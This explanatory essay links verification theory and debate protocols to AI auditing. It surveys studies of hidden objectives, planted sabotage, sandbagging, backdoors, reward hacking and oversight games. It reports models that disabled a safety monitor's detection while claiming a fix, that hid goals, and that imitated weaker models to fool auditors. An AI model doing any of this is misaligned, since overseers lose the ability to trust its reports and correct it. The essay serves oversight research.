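NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, the number 101 proves that the answer to "Does 10,403 have a factor between 2 and 102?" is yes. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

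The definition of NP guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". Suppose an auditor asks whether any input makes a program delete a customer's files. If one does, that input is the proof, and she can check it by running the program. If none does, she may have to rule out every possible input. Some questions have short proofs for both answers, but most researchers doubt that every question in NP does.

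### Asking questions at random

A checker can do much better by asking questions the other side can't predict. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering its questions over several rounds. If a false claim passes each round with probability at most *s*, whatever the prover does, it passes *k* independent rounds with probability at most *sᵏ*. If *s* is one half, the chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

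Freivalds' check tests a matrix multiplication with less work than redoing it, and without asking the prover anything. Suppose a computer claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, each a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recalculating the product by the schoolbook method would take a billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random column *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. That takes at most three million multiplications. If *C* is right, the two results always agree, and if *C* is wrong anywhere, they disagree at least half the time. Twenty rounds take about a seventeenth of the work of the full calculation.

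An ordinary spot check is much weaker. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, checking a requirement at random misses the problem 99 times in 100. The organiser would need 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 100 would be quicker. If the schedule breaks ten requirements, 29 random checks are enough.

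Freivalds' check avoids this problem because every number in *C* has a 50% chance of entering the comparison, so even a single mistake shows up half the time. Theorists can similarly rewrite any proof of a "yes" answer in NP so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a reasonable chance of catching a false proof. But this requires a mathematically exact question. Nobody knows how to rewrite 1,300 transcripts of AI agents so that one bad act leaves a trace in half of them.

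The formula also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic if the verifier is a person. Zhang and colleagues analysed what happens when people sometimes make mistakes in checking. Each extra check protects further against a false claim, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the organiser wrongly rejects a sound entry once in 50 checks, a perfect schedule passes all 29 checks only about 56% of the time (0.98²⁹).

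More checks also leave a tired person less effort for each. Zhang and colleagues found conditions under which many small checks can be reliable even when one big check with the same total effort would not be. But they had to assume the human error rates because their simulations involved only AI models. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

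In an interactive proof, a verifier with polynomial time can check any computation that needs only polynomial memory, even if the computation itself would take exponentially long. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result fails when the computation relies on a black box, such as a person's judgement. Many of an auditor's questions, such as whether an agent's message was deceptive, do rely on one.

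### Debate and the assumption of optimal play

One way around this is to have two provers compete. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its method on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and uses counting primes as an example.

Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her total is wrong, so at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

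Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides play optimally. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably much larger. A judge who sees one answer and its supporting evidence, with no opponent to criticise them, can handle only questions in NP.

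Optimal play is a demanding assumption because Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which of Alice's numbers is false. The theorem puts no limit on how much computing either debater can do. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real models and human judges.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" was encouraging but very simple. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a classifier that couldn't see the rest. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. One debater always argued for the true digit, and neither could lie about a pixel. A human judge may be less impartial than this classifier, and the researchers worried that people would believe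 whatever they wanted to believe.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can't always play optimally. In Beth Barnes's experiments, dishonest debaters won with mistakes that nobody could locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring to explain why. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. With a quick test, both debaters can learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of her ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

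The 2023 protocol avoids this by requiring a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person judges only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. For a model that drafts contracts, this could mean showing a human rater a few sentences from each contract. But the model must be able to justify every passage in full, which may be impossible for the work that is hardest to audit.

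The 2025 protocol lets the debaters skip most of the argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, as before, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice wins points by showing that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If exactly one of her ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't win many points against those estimates, because whichever claim she picks is probably true and Bob's estimate is only slightly off. Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that he can produce good enough estimates with not much more computing than Alice uses, provided she splits each claim into only a few parts.

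However, Bob can also defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on each of its parts. An honest Alice therefore needs what the researchers call a stable argument, which means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ*ε of being wrong, where *ρ* is fairly small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Most studies would still support the drug if nearly a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, and *ρ* is 4. But if an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to defeat the conclusion.

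The first version of this proof defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and fixed the flaw, and the corrected version came out in July 2026, more than a year after the original.

Debate also assumes that one of the two debaters is truthful, as Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. An auditor who suspects all her AI tools can't assume that. The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) use a single prover instead. Guan and colleagues developed a more efficient version in which the verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one, which is impossible with a human witness. The model doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't make its new answer fit the previous one. In a test on image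 recognition, the verifier consulted the judge about 76 times to check computations that would otherwise have needed up to 67 million consultations.

This guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. It also applies only to robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the individual judgements change. Guan and colleagues explain that, without some such restriction, it is known to be impossible to efficiently check computations that rely on a black box.

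Both restrictions are a problem for auditors. The claim that none of 1,300 transcripts records an attack is false if even one does, so it is neither stable nor robust when the argument for it goes transcript by transcript. The protocols work much better for claims about what the agents usually did.

### Why a clearance is harder than a finding

An auditor can often confirm a finding by looking at it. Leike notes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a bug in a program is much easier to confirm once a model has pointed it out than to find. But to clear the program, someone also has to know that it has no other bugs.

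The same is true of testing a model's behaviour. Suppose a model responds dangerously to one in a million random inputs. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss this behaviour is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about three million, or five weeks of testing at one test a second. A more typical audit of 10,000 tests would have about a 1% chance of triggering the behaviour. If the released model received a billion requests a day, the behaviour would occur about a thousand times a day.

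After *n* tests that find no instance of a bad behaviour, an auditor can be 95% confident only that it occurs less than about 3/*n* of the time. This assumes that her tests resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. If somebody has trained the model to misbehave when given a secret password of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possible passwords, and ordinary requests will almost never contain the right one. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can contain planted flaws that nobody can feasibly detect.

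A good reason to use AI tools is that they can help auditors target their tests instead of choosing inputs at random. If a tool can write inputs that provoke the behaviour once in a thousand attempts, 3,000 tests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it, and an auditor could do in an afternoon what would otherwise take weeks. But she can't know how well the tool targets a flaw she hasn't found. If 3,000 tests reveal nothing, the model may be safe, or the tool may have produced the wrong inputs.

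An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the developer for a computer-checked proof that covers every input, or for restrictions that make the dangerous behaviour impossible. For example, it is easier to check that a model's network cable is unplugged than to check that the model will never misuse network access.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that NP doesn't show that checking is easier than producing in general, because NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. His counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

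Defenders of the claim reply that nobody has to accept every possible program. If a customer can't tell whether a contractor's program will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

This is less reassuring if the contractor is trying to deceive the customer, because a program can look as if it obviously stops when it doesn't. Defenders say somebody else could then point out the trick. They cite the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write malicious code that looks innocent. One defender who looked at some of the results found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody had pointed them out.

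Wentworth thinks exposed tricks are weak evidence that checking is easier than producing, since people would mostly fail to notice the cases where it isn't. Defenders of this view have a good answer for computer security, where anyone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. Their answer is weaker for claims about a model's motives, because nobody can settle those by running the code.

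The two sides also disagree about what everyday experience shows. Reviewing a scientific paper usually takes much less time than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth says checking is easier in these cases only because nobody expects reviewers and investigators to catch everything. If a reviewer faced a death sentence for missing an error, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The defenders respond that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that people need only a decent chance of catching bad work to delegate to AI.

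Whether a decent chance of catching a problem is enough depends on what happens when the check fails. A bank that catches 80% of the errors in its loan decisions has a useful process, but a developer with an 80% chance of noticing that its model intends sabotage still has a one-in-five chance of disaster.

In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth applied the argument to ordinary purchases. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find needless flaws he hadn't noticed. Customers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same to happen if people delegate alignment research to AI. He also imagines a product that works only if 100 workers all do their jobs correctly. If it fails, even the worker who made a part may be unable to tell whether that part was to blame.

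Supporters of Christiano's view object that this doesn't address their claim, which is only that checking is easier than producing. It is still easier to notice what is wrong with a refrigerator than to build a better one. That seems right, but it doesn't help auditors much. An auditor needs a check she can afford, and one that costs a thousandth as much as training the model may still be far too expensive. For auditors, Wentworth's examples of defects that people don't know to look for matter more than whether he is right about the comparison.

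### How weaker judges perform

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games to test how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. In one, a model hid a backdoor in a program and an overseer tried to spot it. In another, a judge listened to two debaters and decided which was right. The third was Mafia, a party game about identifying a secret killer. The fourth was a role-play in which an AI tried to escape from the company that built it.

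They measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. From the results, they estimated how well a chain of overseers would do if each trusted model supervised a somewhat stronger one, which then supervised the next, and every step had to succeed. These are their estimates for a chain covering a gap of 400 points in general ability.

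| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fell further when the models being overseen were stronger. Oversight worked best in debate because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not win more often. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers.

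Of the four games, searching code for backdoors is the most like an audit. Its 10% figure is less alarming than it looks, because Engels and colleagues found that more capable attackers weren't better at hiding a backdoor, only more likely to write one that worked. Many of the backdoors would also have been obvious to a person. The estimates come from lines fitted to the results of models that are now old, so the ranking of the games is probably more informative than the percentages.

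*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether an AI critic helps a weaker judge decide if a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems are correct. Sometimes the judge heard only from the model that had written the answer, and sometimes also from a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two.

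In some of the successful pairs, the judge was much weaker than the model it judged. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 28.8% of the logic puzzles by itself, while Opus 4.6, whose answers it judged, solved 60.5%. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 12.5% and 62.5%.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped a judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. One of these judges, a small OpenAI model, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% of them with one.

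A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the method would require less work from auditors. The judges improved mostly at rejecting wrong answers, which is useful for auditing. But five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and all the problems had answers that a program could check. An auditor could test whether a critic was better than her only on cases where she already knew the answer.

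People can also rely too much on an AI system when they are supposed to be checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after questioning an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. The model was right about three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose to 71% after they talked to it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers.

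The average reflects two kinds of mistake. People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model had been wrong, and the wrong answer in about 18% of the cases where it had been right. Some of the 72 successes were luck, because the model happened to give the right answer when people asked again. Only 40 came from people drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them.

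Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people checked a model's answers by doing their own research online, and became more confident in the answers even when those answers were wrong.

None of these people were expert auditors, and the model they questioned dates from 2023. An expert would know more about the subject and might ask better questions. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. An expert may therefore need a better way of checking a model's answers than talking to it.

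Even if auditors could reliably check each statement, a tool could still choose which true statements to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models this mathematically as a debate in which one side has a second aim besides winning. That side can shade each estimate slightly without affecting the verdict. Each change reveals very little, but over many rounds the changes can convey a lot of information about something the judge never asked about. A further check for persistent bias across rounds can limit this, but it gives the judge more work.

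Holland and colleagues measured how much information a debater could convey, not whether it would mislead anyone. Their result could still matter for an audit. Suppose an AI tool reports ten transcripts in which agents expressed concern about breaking the rules, and leaves out a hundred in which they didn't. The auditor could open all ten, confirm every quotation, and still get the wrong idea of how the agents behaved. To discover the omission, she would have to read some transcripts that the tool hadn't chosen.

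## Whether AI tools find what auditors are looking for

Researchers have to test how often AI tools find real flaws, because theory can't predict it. They can plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it. Since 2025 they have run several of these tests, called auditing games, with human teams, AI agents and combinations of the two. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can also see what the people and the tools each contributed.

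### Human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim. Developers often train models using a reward model, which scores answers by imitating human raters. The researchers had Haiku read invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for satisfying 47 of them. It began to satisfy the other five more often too, which suggested that it had learned a general aim to please reward models. They also trained it to keep this aim secret.

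Four teams investigated the model over a few days. To win, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and identify more than 90% of the preferences. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three won. They took 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours to make the crucial discovery. The fourth team, which could only query the model, spent more than 70 hours, never found the aim, and identified less than 15% of the related behaviours.

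The winners all found the invented documents, about 450 among 4.5 million samples of text. The fastest was a single researcher who used a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through almost 200 of the dictionary entries the sentence activated before one led to the documents.

This was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a simple search by meaning, which used a small, separate model and had no access to the target, and one of the documents came up 20th. The autoencoder did work in some cases where the search failed, such as when an auditor had an example of the strange behaviour but no description of it.

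The team that took 10 hours had agreed not to use autoencoders, and an unaided auditor could have done the same work. The team made the model begin its answers with phrases such as "I should remember not to mention", drew hundreds of samples, and noticed references to reward models. It was about to search the training data for those words when a search for a made-up person's name turned up one of the documents.

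In this game, people provided nearly all the judgement, and access to the training data seems to have mattered more than AI tools. The comparison is imperfect because the losing team consisted of outside researchers, while the other teams worked largely from inside Anthropic. The training data also stated the secret in plain English, which auditors can't expect when a flaw arises by accident.

### Agents in the same game

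Anthropic's investigator agent won this game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many copies raised that to 42%. The agent did much worse than the human teams with similar access, even though Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

A 13% success rate can still be useful to an auditor who can recognise the right answer. If ten runs were independent, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The auditor would receive several wrong reports too, but a report that cited the invented documents would be easy to confirm. The pooled rate of 42% is only about what four independent runs would achieve with a perfect judge. Perhaps the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or the system sometimes discarded the right answer when it combined their findings.

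Anthropic's other agents did better at different tasks. One agent, given a description of a behaviour, built tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Another, which searches broadly, found seven of ten planted behaviours. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the agents did best when a person had told them what to look for.

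### How a summary can lose the evidence

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human auditor working with an AI agent. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Anthropic's in-house version of Petri, the agent that stages test situations, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

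He classified all five correctly. Guessing would get all five right one time in 32, but he also had concrete evidence against each saboteur. In one transcript, a manager asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that it had fixed the problem. In another transcript, a saboteur's written reasoning mentioned its "actual hidden goal".

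The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries of individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when the system combined them. Suppose a judge model scores 2,000 transcripts from 1 to 10, and a harmless but erratic model averages 2. A saboteur that behaves identically except in ten transcripts, where it scores 10 instead of 2, averages 2.04. An auditor wouldn't notice that difference in the averages, but would see all ten transcripts near the top after sorting them by score.

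Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the transcripts the agent had ranked highest. With only 3.4 seconds available per transcript, he could not have read them all, let alone staged the situations himself, as the agent had. But he had to supply the judgement missing from the agent's report.

Averages were unusually unhelpful in this game because even the harmless models behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released ones. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But none of the saboteurs tried to avoid detection, and Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. An auditor might then have to compare models' average performance, which the researchers haven't seen their agents do effectively.

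### Models that fail on purpose

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a game at the UK's AISI to test whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the team had given two of them odd behaviors and disguised the third as a larger model.

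A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to pick out the sandbaggers. The team could talk to the models, use AI agents to read transcripts, and apply probes to the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, while guessing would get two or three right on average. The team said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. It also gave each honest model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, although the rules rewarded extreme estimates and it had probably exaggerated.

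Cedar was hard to catch because the first team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model. When asked how many musical instruments were on a list, Cedar miscounted in much the same way as the weaker model. Nothing in its transcripts looked deliberate, because its mistakes were ones an honest, less capable model would make.

The AI readers often misled the team about the honest models. One agent argued that an honest model's score of 49.9% was so close to half that it suggested deliberate calibration. People made similar errors. One honest model was a copy of the team's small trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected it to be more capable, so they found its failures suspicious.

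One tool, a set of probes that look for signs of deception, did point to Cedar. The probes gave high readings on it across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But they also reacted to harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In a second round, the team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It trained models on a single correct answer to a test and checked whether their scores on that test rose. Cedar's scores jumped, so the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also became less suspicious of one honest model. But it ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test that the other sandbagger, Oak, was failing on purpose. The team had flagged Oak in the first round but now lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging, and it finished with two correct answers out of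 five. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

The AI Security Institute tried ten methods in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, and training on a correct answer was the most successful. It restored full performance every time, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it is better at revealing what a model can do than at showing whether the model was hiding that ability. That may be enough for an auditor who only needs to know whether a model is dangerous. However, outside auditors often lack permission to train a model, and somebody has to supply the correct answer, which might be impossible if the model's abilities exceed those of every expert and every trusted model.

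### The tool-to-agent gap

AISI's team gained little from a tool that pointed to the right model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that AI investigators have the same difficulty. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, nearly 12,000 investigations in all. It could submit ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right, though a real auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

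| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write a user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations staged by Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

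The best tools get the target to write something other than its usual replies. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. In ordinary chat, the auditing agent rarely discovered this because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the target had to write a user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

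Without a helper to write many different prompts, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made little difference or made results worse on the others.

Before giving each tool to an agent, Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether its output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

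Agents often leave a good tool unused or use it poorly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue a text without a helper, it never did so. When it could choose how the target's answer began, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

A tool can also distract an agent from what it would otherwise have found. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. This helped them catch models that agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with ordinary chat). But they identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with ordinary chat. The honesty tool was worse because it led targets to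 confess to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

Finally, agents can see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The interpretability tool showed concepts related to the format of programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

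This last difficulty limits how much auditors can benefit from the fact that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Sheshadri and colleagues agree that it is easy to verify whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has to produce the hypothesis first. An expert might be better at that than Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, but the experiment involved no human auditors, so it can't show how much better. A stronger agent might also do better than Haiku 4.5.

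### Dividing the work

If agents are better at producing evidence than at interpreting it, people could concentrate on interpreting it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that divides the work roughly this way. One AI agent suggests prompts, and the auditor decides which to send and reads the replies. A second agent flags possible failures for the auditor to confirm, and a third drafts a report for the auditor to edit. A fourth groups the finished reports, and the company's staff decide which problems matter.

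In one study, 71 students, most with no experience of this work, looked for failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI agents and 12 minutes without. The average share of prompts that provoked a failure was 14.2% with the agents and 4.0% without. Prompts that the students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when the agents were available, perhaps because the students had learned from the agents' suggestions.

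But the students decided what counted as a failure, and the agents may have influenced their decisions. The second agent flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted condition. Students chose the same category of failure as the agent in 96% of the flagged exchanges, and submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. They also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone. They recorded only 51 successful attacks, so they apparently didn't accept every flag as a real failure. Even so, part of the improvement could have come from laxer judging. Park and colleagues suggest that experts could judge the same conversations without knowing which had involved AI help.

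With help, students tried an average of 3.3 strategies each instead of 2.5, a gain that doesn't depend on those judgements. But as a group, the students had covered every strategy without help, so AI suggestions may add more for a lone auditor than for a large and varied team. Some students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one began writing prompts in the same style.

Experts with more time might edit more of the drafts, but the study shows how an auditor can have the final say and still rarely change the AI's draft. Having auditors write down their own verdict before they see the AI's might help, although Park and colleagues didn't test this.

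The system fully automates the grouping of reports, and Anthropic's agent lost the evidence of sabotage at a similar step. Staff can still open the original conversations from the dashboard, so a careful reader could recover what the grouping hides, as Bowman did. The four industry practitioners who tried the system wanted to evaluate the auditing agents as well as the chatbot, and one described the job as managing the agents that do the testing.

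### What planted flaws can show

A game can prove that a tool misses a particular flaw, but a success doesn't show as clearly that the tool would work in a real audit, because natural flaws may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Some planted flaws are probably too easy to find. The invented documents in the first game described the target's secret, whereas a natural flaw might come from faint patterns across millions of examples. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can also leave traces inside it that interpretability tools pick up. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags for its own reasons.

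Other test models may be harder to audit than ordinarily trained models, because researchers deliberately trained many of them to keep their secrets, which ordinary training might not do. Cedar had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so auditors couldn't catch it by reading its chain of thought. A model that had to work out when to fail might reveal this in its reasoning, at least while that reasoning remained readable.

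The method of planting a flaw can matter more than the choice of tool. AuditBench tested the agent on models that had been trained in different ways to have the same 14 behaviours. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% when they had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger kind. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of model best represents future systems, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

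Attempts to plant a behaviour in a model sometimes fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the one used for the main results. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. If a target hardly ever shows its supposed flaw, an agent that fails to report it hasn't missed much.

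Auditing agents have also found behaviour in Claude that nobody planted, such as the drift towards spiritual themes. This is better evidence that the agents work on natural flaws, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

The games are even weaker evidence about targets that are more capable than their auditors. Several successes depended on writing the first words of the target's answer to get it to reveal information, and Marks and colleagues doubt that this will keep working as models get better at concealing information. Treutlein and colleagues also warn that a target may recognise that it is being audited.

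Cedar is the closest of these cases to a superhuman target, because it was a strong model passing for a weaker one. It had about 70 billion weights, and its imitation of an 8-billion-weight model fooled both people and AI readers. Cedar was trained to do this and did not develop the strategy on its own, but a developer that wanted to deceive its auditors could train a model the same way.

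## Whether the errors of the tools can be measured

A test with five models can show that an auditing method can work, but it gives little evidence of how often the method fails. In Anthropic's saboteur test, a person and an AI agent together caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. A method that missed 63% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. An auditor who wants to rely on a tool needs to count its mistakes on many more cases whose answers she already knows.

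Some evaluators already depend on such tools. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses AI tools to find cheating in its own tests of AI agents. If the tools miss cheating, the test scores will overstate what the models can do.

### Transcripts with known answers

By 2025 METR was using judge models to look for cheating in its evaluations, but it had no reliably labelled transcripts to test them on, so it built a set. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes this set, which contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and judged that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained some behaviour that could spoil a test.

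METR cared most about sandbagging and reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. It found 103 transcripts of models reward hacking unprompted. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. It then had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

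The judge models read each transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. A lower threshold for flagging transcripts catches more bad behaviour but raises more false alarms. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate its best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the target's reasoning from the judges made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, but made sandbagging harder to detect.

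Hall and Thompson reran the test in October 2026 with two of METR's judges and three newer models. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news report on their work, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98%. GPT-5 had also been METR's best judge overall, and Hall and Thompson used a prompt close to METR's, so newer models probably don't explain the rise from 87%. The teams may have used different transcripts, and chance also matters with so few cases. If a judge misses 2 cases out of 100, its true miss rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%.

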